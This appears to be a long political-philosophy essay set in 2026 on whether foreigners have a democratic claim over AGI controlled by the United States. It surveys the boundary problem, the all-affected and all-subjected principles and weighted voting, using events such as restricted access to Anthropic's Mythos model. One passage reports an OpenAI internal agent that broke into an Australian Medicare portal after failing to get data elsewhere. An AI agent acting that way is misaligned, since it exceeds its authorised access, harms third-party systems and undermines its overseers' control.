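# Do non-Americans have a democratic claim over an AGI controlled by the United States?

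## The question, its terms and the American hold on advanced AI

American officials and companies make decisions about artificial intelligence that affect citizens of other countries, who cannot vote in American elections. If the United States comes to control artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do), the effects abroad could be very large. Whether foreigners would then have a democratic claim to a say is a question for political philosophy, and events of 2026 have also made it a practical one.

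On 7 April 2026 the San Francisco company Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of a new model, Mythos, because it could find security holes in software with unprecedented speed. A consortium of large American firms would test it first. In Nairobi, The Standard's *IMF boss warns global system not ready for AI cyber threats* reported concern that foreign companies would miss vital preparations. Kenya leads Africa in mobile money, so a flaw in payment software there could affect many people. Anthropic's Project Glasswing was meant to give big technology and financial firms a head start on repairs. FinDev Gateway (2026), a site about financial services for the poor, found it unclear whether or how this would protect mobile-money operators and community banks in developing countries.

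Japan fared better. In May the Nikkei newspaper reported that the country's three largest banks would get Mythos within weeks and had probably learned this from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent at a meeting in Japan, according to Reuters' *Japan's megabanks set to access Anthropic's Mythos as soon as this month* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including the Japanese government and several Japanese financial institutions, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*.

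So a depositor in Osaka may have gained some protection eight weeks after the first American firms began work, while a mobile-money user in Nairobi had no assurance of any. Neither had a vote. Anthropic may well have chosen wisely, because a model that finds flaws quickly would help thieves as well as banks, and when American firms repair widely used software they protect everyone who runs it. But that would not settle whether the company had the standing to choose for people in Osaka and Nairobi, or whether it owed them a part in the choice.

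### Terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as people can. In *AGI and Democracy* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal set the threshold at the level of the median human in any cognitive function, while OpenAI speaks of systems "generally smarter than humans". On any of these definitions, AGI is a political matter as well as an economic one. Lazar and Pascal reason that a system better than most people at all cognitive tasks would very likely also be better at governing, including designing and enforcing rules, and that institutions from clubs to government agencies would be strongly tempted to hand such work over to it. An AGI is US-controlled when the US government, or American companies answerable to it, decide on its training, behaviour and release.

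Legitimacy is the moral standing of a power to make decisions for people. Perceived legitimacy is those people's belief that the power has the right to decide. A population may accept a ruler who has no right to rule, or resent one who does. Opinion polls can partly measure perceived legitimacy but cannot settle whether the belief is correct. Legality is different from both. An official can act within the law of one country and still lack any standing to decide for the people of another.

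Political scientists also separate two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from people having a say in decisions, and output legitimacy comes from decisions serving people well. Nobody in Nairobi took part in the choice about Mythos, so it had no input legitimacy there. It may have had a good deal of output legitimacy if early repairs kept criminals out of Kenyan accounts. Political scientists have long disagreed about how far output legitimacy can make up for a lack of input legitimacy. Not every form of consultation gives people a say, either. Lazar and Pascal distinguish democratic inputs from democratic control, because a company that invites comments still sets the agenda and chooses where comments are welcome.

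### The boundary problem

Input legitimacy presupposes a group of people entitled to take part in a democratic decision, which political theorists call the demos. Writing on AI and democracy often leaves unclear who belongs to it. Lazar and Pascal object that "a few people at very few companies" are making the choice to pursue AGI, and they want publics to make it. But they variously refer to "the affected public", "democratic publics" and "we the People", which could be groups of very different sizes. The first might include most of humanity, including people who live under dictatorships, while the last, which is the opening phrase of the US Constitution, could mean only Americans.

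The political theorist Frederick Whelan examined this difficulty, the boundary problem, in a 1983 essay. Before a vote on whether foreigners should have a say over the release of American AI models, for example, someone has to decide who may vote. Limiting the vote to American citizens already treats foreigners as outside the demos, while opening it to everyone in the world already treats them as part of it. In either case, the losers could object that the wrong people had voted, even if the majority were large. A preliminary vote to choose the electorate does not help, because it needs an electorate of its own, and so on without end. Whelan concluded that democratic theory alone cannot solve the problem.

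In practice, wars, treaties and migrations settled the question by fixing the borders of states. Most democratic theorists took the resulting peoples as given and asked how they should govern themselves. A common defence of this practice is the nationalist argument that a nation exists before its political institutions and is the proper demos.

In *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius argues that Whelan's conclusion overlooks a distinction between democracy as a method of decision and democracy as a normative ideal. A method such as majority rule cannot produce the list of voters it needs. But if the ideal is that people should have influence over the decisions that affect them, it already contains a test of membership, which a philosopher can apply without an election. On this reading, Whelan's regress shows that a vote cannot settle who belongs to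 the demos, but it leaves the question open to argument. Arrhenius also points out that there are several boundary problems, and that the most discussed may be about people's capabilities as political agents. The dispute over AGI is different, since it concerns competent adults who live under another government.

Two tests of membership dominate the debate. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should be able to influence it. Under the all-subjected principle, everyone whom a power binds or coerces should have a say in its use. The tests can yield different results for the same person. The mobile-money user in Nairobi had interests at stake in Anthropic's choice, but it is much less clear that Anthropic or the United States bound or coerced her.

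### American control at the end of 2026

Private companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the leading AI models and choose what to train and how a model should behave. The US government does not run a leading AI laboratory, but since June 2026 federal officials have increasingly helped decide when a model comes out and who gets it first.

The formal basis is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June. He gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, determines which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A participating company can ask whether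 a model under development qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", and select those partners together with officials. The public may get the model well after those partners do. Nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

The order contains no provision for foreign governments or foreign publics. Its declared aims include American security and "global AI dominance". It directs officials to help American institutions, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, obtain defensive tools. Community banks in Kenya face the same sort of attack but are not covered. The order also gives nobody, American or foreign, a right to enforce against the US government in court.

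On paper a company can decline to take part. A writer at Just Security, a law and policy site, noted that the president could not lawfully have made the scheme compulsory through this order, because it cites no statute and the courts would quickly stop a permit system without one. Other analysts think the scheme has become compulsory in practice. Adam Conner makes this case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's strongest models off the market. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, having told the government who was taking part, and said officials had requested the limited release. The company's head, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". On 8 July, according to press reports, the administration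 approved a broad launch. Conner argues that these steps together amount to a licensing regime, although no single step creates one.

Like the administration's opponents on the left, the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation describes the order as a de facto regime of involuntary licensing or preapproval in *What Should Be Done* (2026). However, OpenAI complied with a request, and its compliance does not show what would have happened if it had refused. Conner infers that the treatment of Anthropic worked as an implicit threat to every other developer. The inference is reasonable, though Conner is a critic of the administration and also grants that the action against Mythos may itself have been legitimate. "De facto licensing" is best understood as a description of how companies now behave under unchanged law.

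The rules are also secret. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Only participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, know the details, according to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the administration then declined to produce key papers, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Conner (2026) pointed out in October, in *The Many Open Questions*, that nobody outside the process can tell whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments, and for people abroad this is the most important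 gap.

Reporters at Axios' *AI+ Government* called the pattern a "shadow AI policy", a series of interventions in particular companies without clear rules. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the London defence institute RUSI, describes how the question of who may use the strongest models has quietly moved out of open politics and into national security. That shift weakens Americans' say as well, though they keep some means of reversing it. The Center for American Progress proposes hearings in Congress, mandatory disclosure, judicial review and a congressional override, all of which depend on American institutions. A Japanese or Kenyan citizen who shared all of Conner's complaints would have no representative in Congress to take them to.

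These arrangements fall well short of a government AGI project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) analyses a single programme under direct government control, which is at the extreme end of the forms that state involvement could take. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The government might not need to nationalise any companies to pursue one. The Defense Production Act allows the president to control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept defence contracts, so a government project could in principle take the computing power that private training runs need. Lawyers disagree about how far the Act's powers extend.

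In a centralised project, officials would decide what to train, whereas now they mainly influence release and early access. This might give Americans a clearer line of accountability. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that Congress give a board of technical experts on AI risk binding authority over key decisions, including the training of new models. Foreigners would have no more say in choosing this board than they have in the secret framework of 2026, so the question of their claim arises under both arrangements.

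### Three scenarios

How much American control matters to people elsewhere depends on what else they can do. Three scenarios cover most of the range.

In scenario A the United States leads but rivals are close. In 2025 Covino and Delaney cited expert estimates that Chinese AI lagged by only seven to ten months, in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*. A year later the Center for American Progress still saw a clear American lead, but counted the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the developers of frontier models. A government that dislikes Washington's terms can then seek better ones by turning to another supplier or threatening to. But choosing between suppliers doesn't give it a say in what either of them does. The computer scientist Aditya Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, complains that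 the rest of the world has little say in how the technology is built, tested and governed, even as the two powers compete.

In Scenario B, the world depends on American AI but its states remain independent. Some clinics in Nairobi already depend on it. Penda Health, a network of primary-care clinics, uses a tool called AI Consult that checks clinicians' decisions during a visit. Thitu (2025) explained in *How Penda Health Leverages AI to Enhance Clinical Safety* that the clinic's software sends non-identifiable patient information to OpenAI's servers at set points. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), a study by researchers from Penda, Nairobi County and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits across 15 clinics, with and without the tool, and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors among clinicians who had it. Patients benefit from this dependence, so they would lose out if the service stopped.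 Kenya's parliament can regulate or close the clinics, but it cannot make Washington let an American company keep serving them.

Governments became more aware of this position in June. According to the Atlantic Council, African officials learned of the withdrawal of Anthropic's models from the news, three days late. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that politicians in many countries were alarmed by their reliance on American systems.

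In scenario C the United States has a decisive advantage, a lead in technology large enough to let it overrule every other state. Other governments would continue to exist only as long as the United States allowed it. This scenario is hypothetical, though people who plan for AGI take it seriously. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the leaders of a government project to work out in advance how to use such an advantage without using violence, provoking retaliation or depriving adversaries of their sovereignty. She warns that this may be impossible, in which case the project should be willing to put diplomacy first.

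More than one scenario can hold at once, because each describes the relation between the United States and another country. At the end of 2026, China roughly fits scenario A, while Kenya is closer to scenario B.

The strength of a democratic claim, and of the objections to it, depends on the scenario, so an argument that succeeds in one may fail in another. A patient whose clinic could switch to a rival system next month has less at stake in a decision in San Francisco than one whose clinic has no substitute. Both have less at stake than people whose government the United States could overrule at will. The objection that foreigners should look to their own governments for protection is strongest in scenario A, where those governments have alternatives, and weakest in scenario C, where they could protect their citizens only as far as the United States allowed.

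## The claim that everyone affected should have a say

The three scenarios differ mainly in how much American decisions can change lives elsewhere. Supporters of the all-affected principle believe such effects give foreigners a democratic claim. Fung and Gray's *The All-Affected Principle* traces the idea to a maxim in the emperor Justinian's law code, that what touches all must have the approval of all. The American political scientist Robert Dahl gave the modern version in 1970, arguing that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. Dahl doubted that anyone would find a better general principle of inclusion, but he worried about where it led. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people in his country should take part in American elections because the results affected them so profoundly. Dahl wondered whether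 the friend had a point.

### What the principle requires, and why

Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, makes Dahl's sentence more precise before criticising it. In his version, competent adults should have an equal right to take part in a decision if, and only if, the decision is likely to affect their interests significantly. The "only if" means the principle can exclude people as well as include them. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, prefers a looser version in which influence comes in degrees. He counts a person as relevantly affected when she would be better off under one possible outcome of a choice than under another, on some agreed measure of what matters. By this test, the mobile-money user in Nairobi had a stake in the release of Mythos if earlier repairs would have made her safer, even if no thief ever touched her account.

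One argument for giving everyone affected a say is that people's interests count equally. Losing a month's savings to fraud is as bad in Nairobi as in Boston. Equality of interests is not enough to justify a say by itself, because a conscientious official could weigh everyone's interests without consulting anyone. But officials and voters both tend to neglect people who have no vote. Arrhenius imagines a US government that wants to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Fallout from a site in Nevada would harm only Americans, while fallout from a site near the Mexican border would harm only Mexicans. The government holds a referendum among its own citizens, and they choose the border site. Even though every American had a vote and the count was honest, few people would call this a good example of democracy.

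Arrhenius also gives a real example. Sweden built its Barsebäck nuclear plant across the water from Copenhagen, with the whole city inside a 40-kilometre radius. Swedes controlled the choice of site through their parliament, while Danes could do little more than lobby. Even if the Swedish ministers had cared deeply about Copenhagen, the Danes would still have been relying on their goodwill. This suggests a further ground for the principle, which is self-government, the idea that people should not have their lives settled by powers beyond their control. Lagerspetz takes this to be the principle's underlying justification.

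Fung and Gray take their own example from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock* (2021), in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some regions get a milder climate or escape the rising sea, while others get worse storms. The state government is too libertarian to care, and the federal government is too dysfunctional to notice. Foreign governments send spies, and one sends soldiers. Fung and Gray then imagine that the United States is well governed, stands to gain on balance, and has a population that fully supports the project. American democracy would have worked, but people in the countries that lost would still have had no part in it.

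An AGI project could have the same structure. A company or an agency would act under one country's law, the effects would cross every border, and that country's citizens might reasonably expect to benefit overall. The analogy is imperfect because nobody can opt out of sulphur in the stratosphere, whereas some effects of AGI would reach people only if their governments and firms let the systems in. The comparison therefore fits the risk of a catastrophic accident better than the use of AGI software in a clinic.

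### Goodin's route to a worldwide electorate

In 2007, the philosopher Robert Goodin asked whom a decision affects. According to reader's notes (2021) on his article, *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, he began with ordinary electorates. Sharing a territory or a history seems a good basis for voting together because people who live side by side keep affecting one another. If so, their interlocking interests justify voting together, and territory is only a rough and sometimes poor guide to those interests. For example, a national fishing quota binds only that country's fishermen, but it affects foreign fishermen too.

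Goodin then examined the word "affected", which most naturally covers people whose situation a decision actually changes. Lagerspetz reconstructs the problem with this reading using a choice between two options, one of which would change only A's situation and the other only B's. Suppose that Anthropic could extend early access to one more country, either Japan or Kenya, and put the choice to a vote. If Japan wins, only the Japanese see a change, so only they should have voted, but if Kenya wins, only Kenyans should have. The reading is circular because nobody can draw up the list of voters until the vote is over, and the result may depend on the list. It also excludes the losers, although the Kenyans who missed out had as much at stake as the Japanese who benefited.

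The obvious fix is to include everyone whom any of the options could affect, so that both Japanese and Kenyans vote. But somebody chose those options, and people left off the list, such as Brazilians, have an interest in that choice too. The list has no natural limit, because money or time spent on one purpose could have been spent on another. So nearly everyone has a possible stake in nearly every decision. Goodin accepted this conclusion and thought that, in principle, "virtually everyone" should have a vote on "virtually everything", wherever the decision was made.

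He did not expect anyone to organise such votes, and recommended looking for the best feasible approximation. One candidate was international law under which people would receive compensation when foreign decisions damaged their interests.

Lagerspetz thinks that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one and that it ruins the principle, because theorists wanted a test for drawing boundaries between electorates and this reading implies that there should be none. Approximating the principle doesn't solve the problem. If it is impractical for all of humanity to decide something, it does not follow that the next largest group, such as a state, should decide it, since the same practical reasons may count against the state and in favour of a town.

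This is a good objection to the all-affected principle as a general theory of boundaries, but it weakens a claim about AGI much less. A decision to train a system that might cause a worldwide catastrophe or upend every labour market would affect nearly everyone, even on a narrow reading of "affected". That conclusion doesn't depend on Goodin's argument about alternative uses of a dollar. Lagerspetz himself observes that even the most ardent cosmopolitans would entrust only a handful of genuinely global issues to a world government. Whether to build AGI is a strong candidate to be one of those issues, unlike the question of which American schools should use it.

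### Macdonald's narrower reading

Terry Macdonald, in *The All-Affected Principle and Global Political Legitimacy*, objects to Goodin's view for a different reason. She argues that if everyone has a claim to a vote on everything, the principle could simply say that every human being deserves an equal voice, without mentioning effects. Her own reading starts from institutions that already govern in practice, including companies and charities as well as states. Studying what an existing institution does and whom it affects is more manageable than listing everyone its decisions might conceivably affect. Dahl wrote only about governments, but Macdonald's reading applies directly to OpenAI and Anthropic.

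Her second condition is that the institution must be able to advance the interests of the person who seeks a place in it. Companies often invite "stakeholders" to consultations, but she thinks these are commonly public relations, because a company is not equipped to serve most of the outside interests it affects. Someone whose neighbourhood a firm pollutes may gain little from a seat inside the firm if everyone else there wants the opposite. They may do better through a regulator, or through a body whose other members share their aims.

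This counts against the popular proposal to give people from other countries seats on American AI laboratories' advisory panels. A Kenyan on such a panel would be close to the source of the effects, but the laboratory has commercial purposes and increasingly serves American security policy as well. On Macdonald's test, the Kenyan might have a better claim to a place in a separate body that has its own powers and includes others in the same position.

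Macdonald acknowledges that her approach can leave existing injustices unchallenged because it starts from existing institutions. Admitting more people to an unjust institution may even make it seem more legitimate and strengthen it.

### Influence in proportion to stakes

One person, one vote fits poorly with the principle that everyone affected should have a say, because decisions affect some people more than others. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey's *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), quoted by Arrhenius, argues that "[p]ower in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes". On this view, equal votes are right only when people have about the same at stake. Some existing practices come close to proportional power, such as the parent-teacher associations that Fung and Gray mention, which are normally open to a school's parents and teachers but not to the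 rest of the neighbourhood.

If people choose between two options and each votes for the one that is better for her, weighting each vote by how much the choice affects the voter ensures that the option with the greater total benefit wins. This is because adding up the weighted votes on each side is the same as adding up the gains and losses. With equal votes, that option may lose. If two people would each gain 1 unit from a policy and a third would lose 10, the policy passes by two votes to one and leaves the group 8 units worse off. With proportional weights, it fails by 10 to 2. Arrhenius notes a version of this result in which the units measure whatever matters for social justice. All versions assume that people know their own interests and vote on them.

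### Three decisions about AGI

Under proportional influence, Americans' share would vary from decision to decision. The following example uses invented stakes and a world of 100 people, 4 of them American, which is close to the true proportion.

The first decision is whether to train an AGI at all. Everyone faces the same risk of disaster and the same prospect of general benefits, which gives each person a stake of 10 units. Americans also pay for the project and host its data centres, which raises each American's stake to 15.

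The second decision is what behaviour to build into the system, such as which requests it refuses and how far it defers to officials. Each foreigner again has 10 units at stake, while each American has 40 because American courts, schools and agencies would rely on the system most.

The third is who gets access and the resulting gains. Suppose the AGI yields 1,000 units of income. Either the 4 Americans keep it all and get 250 each, or all 100 people share it equally and get 10 each. Sharing would cost each American 240 units and give each foreigner 10.

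| Decision (all stakes invented) | Stake per American | Stake per foreigner | Total for 4 Americans | Total for 96 foreigners | American share of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to train | 15 | 10 | 60 | 960 | 6% |
| What behaviour to build in | 40 | 10 | 160 | 960 | 14% |
| Who gets access and gains | 240 | 10 | 960 | 960 | 50% |

Under a rule that gave an equal vote to everyone with a significant stake, the American share would be 4% in every row.

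The last row is surprising because Americans have the most influence over the decision in which their interests conflict most with everyone else's. Any dispute over a fixed sum gives this result, because one side gains whatever the other loses, so the two totals match and the weighted vote is a tie. The tie breaks if the units measure well-being instead of money, because the same income does more for a poor person than for a rich one. If each unit were worth four times as much to the average foreigner, the American share of the vote would fall to 20% and sharing would win easily.

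The stakes also depend on the scenario. In scenario C, the American system might shape courts and schools everywhere. Foreigners' stake in its behaviour could then rise to 40 as well, and the American share would drop to 4%. Individuals' stakes can also differ from the average. A patient at a Nairobi clinic that relies on an American model, for example, may have more at stake in access than an American who never uses one.

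Supporters of weighted votes also disagree about the rule. *The All Affected Principle* (Angell and Huseby 2020) defends weighting each person's vote by how much the decision affects them, as the table does. A rival rule gives everyone the same total voting power across all decisions. If people divided that power among decisions in proportion to their stakes, the American share of the third decision would be only about 9%, because heavy influence there would use up most of each American's voting power.

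This uncertainty does not change the fact that Americans, with 4% of the world's population, would need an average stake 24 times as large as a foreigner's to hold even half of the influence. Their stake might be that much larger in a dispute over how to divide the gains from AGI, but it is hard to see how it could be in a decision that puts everyone's life at risk.

### Nozick's suitors

The argument so far depends on the premise that being affected by a decision supports a claim to influence it. Robert Nozick denied this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his example, four men propose marriage to a woman. Her answer will affect their lives profoundly, perhaps more than any law will, yet nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries. The right to decide is hers alone. If Nozick is correct, foreigners cannot establish a claim over AGI just by showing how much it will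 change their lives.

One reply is that not every effect counts. Arrhenius discusses "nosy preferences", such as a man's disgust at what his neighbour reads. The disgust may make him miserable, but it gives him no say over what the neighbour reads, so a sound measure of stakes would leave it out. This reply is more convincing for the disgusted man than for the suitors, because their disappointment is a legitimate loss.

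Goodin (2011) gives a better answer in *Democratically Binding*. He argues that an ideal democracy would let everyone vote but limit what they may vote about. The electorate could not, for example, decide how someone answers a marriage proposal. The problem is that someone has to decide what else is off limits, and an AI company may well claim that its own models should be.

The suitors example supports such a company more on some decisions than on others. Training a system that may escape human control is more like the nuclear tests, because it puts people in danger, which the woman's choice of husband does not. Ordinary ownership does not include a right to expose strangers to serious risk. Denying access is more like the marriage case. A company that declines to serve a Kenyan bank withholds a benefit, and the bank was not entitled to that benefit merely because it would have been useful.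 Lagerspetz thinks it is clear that only harms can create a right to participate. On that view, foreigners have a stronger claim to a say over training than over access, although much of the alarm abroad in 2026 was about access.

The distinction between harming people and withholding a benefit from them is not always clear. A powerful model can help thieves find security flaws that a bank cannot repair without the model. A clinic may come to depend on a service and then lose it because of a US government order. In both cases people are worse off than if the technology had never existed, so the comparison with a disappointed suitor no longer fits.

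### Too many voters, and no agreed measure

Goodin claimed that including people who have nothing at stake does no harm, because they would vote at random, their votes would cancel out, and the people with real interests would determine the result. If he were right, a small nation would have no reason to resist annexation by a large one, so long as its people could vote. But people with nothing at stake vote on prejudices, mistaken beliefs about their interests, and opinions about how others should live. In Lagerspetz's example of a thousand affected people in an electorate with a million others, the million could therefore decide the outcome for the thousand.

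A worldwide vote on every AI question could therefore be bad for Kenyans too, since a majority on other continents would set the rules for their clinics. But the present arrangement is also over-inclusive. Most Americans have nothing significant at stake in whether a model stays available in Nairobi, yet only Americans can vote for or against the officials who might withdraw it.

Proportional weights would help, because a person with no stake would have no weight, but they require a measure of stakes. Philosophers have proposed several measures for theories of justice, such as John Rawls's "primary goods" and Amartya Sen's "capabilities". Arrhenius warns that these may not transfer, since what matters for a person's well-being can differ from what should give her power over a decision. Even an agreed measure would be hard to apply to AGI. Someone who expects AGI mainly to raise incomes will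 assign different weights from someone who expects mass unemployment or a catastrophe, and a vote about AGI would often be about that same disagreement. People would also have an incentive to exaggerate what they stand to lose.

Arrhenius answers this objection by distinguishing an ideal from a method of decision. Utilitarians cannot calculate total welfare every time they act, so they follow rules of thumb and judge those rules by the ideal. Similarly, countries already leave some issues to town councils and others to parliaments, which roughly gives more influence to people with more at stake. Lagerspetz doubts the comparison because utilitarians have a single quantity to maximise, so they can say in theory which rule comes closest to their ideal. The all-affected principle is only one requirement among several, and an arrangement may be closer to the whole ideal in one respect and further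 from it in another.

Lagerspetz has the stronger argument when the choice is between two detailed reforms. But for AGI, the most important comparison is between giving the 96% of people who live outside the United States some influence over a decision that endangers them and giving them none. Giving them some influence comes closer to the principle on any plausible measure.

### Being heard and having a vote

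People can have a claim to influence a decision without having a claim to vote on it. Fung and Gray list weaker forms of influence, including the standing to speak at a council or the United Nations, and laws that oblige decision-makers to review how their choices affect others. They also suggest a modest use of the principle as a tripwire that prompts democrats to investigate when a decision harms people who had no influence over it. The investigation may find that the real problem lies elsewhere. Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, distinguishes "equalities", such as the vote, which states distribute equally, from "equities", which concern people's essential interests. Foreigners could have equities in American AI policy without having a vote in American elections.

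The weaker forms of a say are easier to grant but easier to ignore. An official can review the effects on Kenya, file the review and change nothing. If people should have a say because the powerful neglect those without influence, a hearing that doesn't affect the decision is a poor remedy.

An incident in 2026 showed how little influence Australia had by default. Early on 19 June, local time, OpenAI was using an internal agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to Australia's parliament, the agent failed to obtain non-public data from one health agency and then hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health scheme. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by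 12 August. On 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the breach, the team emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the message for nearly 36 hours, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

The agent did not reach anyone's medical records (Smalley and Greig, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said its direct effects were minor (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform his government (Mcguirk, *Australia's prime minister criticizes OpenAI over government website security breach*, 2026). The company apologised for the breach and for its slow response, and said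 it would send its chief strategy officer to appear before a parliamentary committee in Sydney (SBS News, *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites*, 2026).

This case is a real example of Goodin's circularity. Before the agent started work, nobody could have known that it would affect Australia's Medicare officials. It tried their portal only after failing elsewhere, and a similar agent with a different task might have ended up in a Canadian or Kenyan system. Everyone whose government keeps data online was possibly affected, but a worldwide vote on one research task would be absurd. Australians could more reasonably demand general rules requiring safeguards on agents that can reach the internet, prompt notice when something goes wrong, and an executive who has to answer questions afterwards.

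Their government is now writing such rules. In November it announced plans for a safety regulator and binding standards for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The standards would cover security during a model's development and require companies to report incidents quickly. It was unclear whether the June breach had broken any existing Australian law, and a government review suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. These measures wouldn't give Australians a vote on what OpenAI trains, but they may protect Australians better than a tiny fraction of a worldwide vote would. However, Australia can set conditions because AI companies want to do business there, and a poorer country with a smaller market might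 not even get a hearing.

A critic of the all-affected principle could say that the breach wronged Australia whatever one thinks about democracy, because breaking into a government's computers violates its rights. That seems the best description of the hack itself, but a less satisfactory one of what followed. For four weeks OpenAI had a record of the incident while the flaw in the portal remained open, and the company alone decided when Australians would find out.

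## The claim that everyone subject to a power should have a say

The Medicare breach affected Australians, but neither OpenAI nor the United States ordered them to do anything. Many democratic theorists think this difference determines who has a claim to a say. They think democracy is about making rules, so a person has a claim only if they have to live under the rules, not just because they are affected.

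### Why many theorists prefer subjection

Goodin and Arrhenius reject the all-subjected principle, but they explain its appeal fairly in *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (Bowman, 2022). In their formulation, everyone who would be subject to a proposed law, and nobody else, should have a vote on it. The principle draws on an idea from Rousseau and Kant that free people give laws to themselves. A people governs itself when the same people make the rules and must follow them. Merely being affected by a decision has no such link to self-government. For example, a Brazilian decision to plant more coffee does not govern Kenyan growers, even if it cuts their earnings.

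The principle also easily explains why Nozick's suitors have no claim to vote on whom the woman marries. She disappoints the three or four men she turns down, but she does not impose a rule on any of them.

Its other attraction is realism. It seems to give the vote to roughly the people who already have it, whereas the all-affected principle could give everyone a vote on everything. Dahl moved towards this view nine years after he proposed that everyone affected should take part, when he wrote that every person subject to a government and its laws has a right to belong to the demos. That would give his Latin American friend no vote in the United States, however much American policy changed his life.

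Who should have a say depends on what "subject" means. American law may bind a person, American officials may coerce her, or they may be able to interfere with her whenever they like. Who counts as subject can differ across these three senses, and it differs greatly in the case of AI.

### When American law binds foreigners

On the legal reading, a person is subject to a law if a court could apply it to her, even if a prosecution is unlikely. Goodin and Arrhenius imagine that Sweden proposes to ban online betting sites. If the ban covers only people who live in Sweden, an Australian has no claim to vote on it. If Sweden bans running such a site anywhere in the world, it purports to bind everyone, so everyone should have a vote.

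States do pass laws of the second kind. The American ban on giving "material support" to terrorists covers people of any nationality in any country. In his 2016 article *Enfranchising all-subjected, worldwide*, Goodin pointed to many such laws and argued that the all-subjected principle, too, would greatly enlarge the electorate. This weakens the claim that the principle is realistic. People who adopt it to keep foreigners out of their elections must either let some of them vote or stop making laws that bind them. Goodin reports that people tend to abandon the principle quickly when he points this out.

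They have two better responses. One is to read laws narrowly. Read broadly, a rule that drivers in Britain must wear seat belts could require everyone on earth to wear one if they drive in Britain, which would make the whole world subject to British traffic law. *The Proper Scope of the All-Subjected Principle* (Inoue 2024) describes how critics use this result to argue that the principle is absurd, and how the political theorist Arash Abizadeh tries to avoid it by holding that a law limited to one territory requires nothing of people elsewhere. Inoue finds this reply implausible and proposes a different one. But even if a narrow reading works for seat belts, it can't help with a law meant to apply abroad.

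In the other response, David Miller, a political theorist at Oxford, would give outsiders a vote only if a significant proportion of a state's laws applied to them. Goodin and Arrhenius answer that nobody can count laws sensibly, since a legislature can pass the same ten rules as one statute or as ten. They add that a few laws with heavy penalties may matter more to someone than hundreds of trivial ones. And if "significant" means "important to the person", the test again depends on how the laws affect people. In *Enfranchising all subjected* (2024), a later version of the argument, they suggest treating subjection as a special way of being affected.

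Miller's threshold seems reasonable for deciding who can vote in congressional elections, which settle thousands of matters that concern only Americans. It is much less reasonable for deciding whether foreigners should have any say over a particular American rule that they have to obey.

The United States applies its controls on advanced chips to some foreign companies outside its territory. Under the foreign direct product rule, it claims control over some goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. In October 2022 the Commerce Department extended the rule to advanced computing chips bound for China. A Taiwanese manufacturer that ships a restricted chip to a Chinese customer can therefore break American law without operating in America.

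A defender of the rule could say that the manufacturer accepted it by buying American machines. Goodin and Arrhenius discuss a similar idea from the law of nuisance, under which someone who builds a house next to a smoky factory cannot complain about the smoke. But chipmakers had already filled their plants with American equipment when the United States extended the rule, so they are more like someone whose house was there before the factory.

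Even so, the legal version supports only a small claim, which covers one set of rules and belongs to the people who run and staff the foreign firms. American law imposes no duty on Taiwanese voters in general. They could instead use Criddle's argument in *Extraterritoriality's Empire* that the right to self-determination entitles each national polity to decide on the laws and institutions that govern its own territory. If he is right, the remedy may be fewer American rules that reach into Taiwan, in which case Taiwanese people would not need a vote in Washington.

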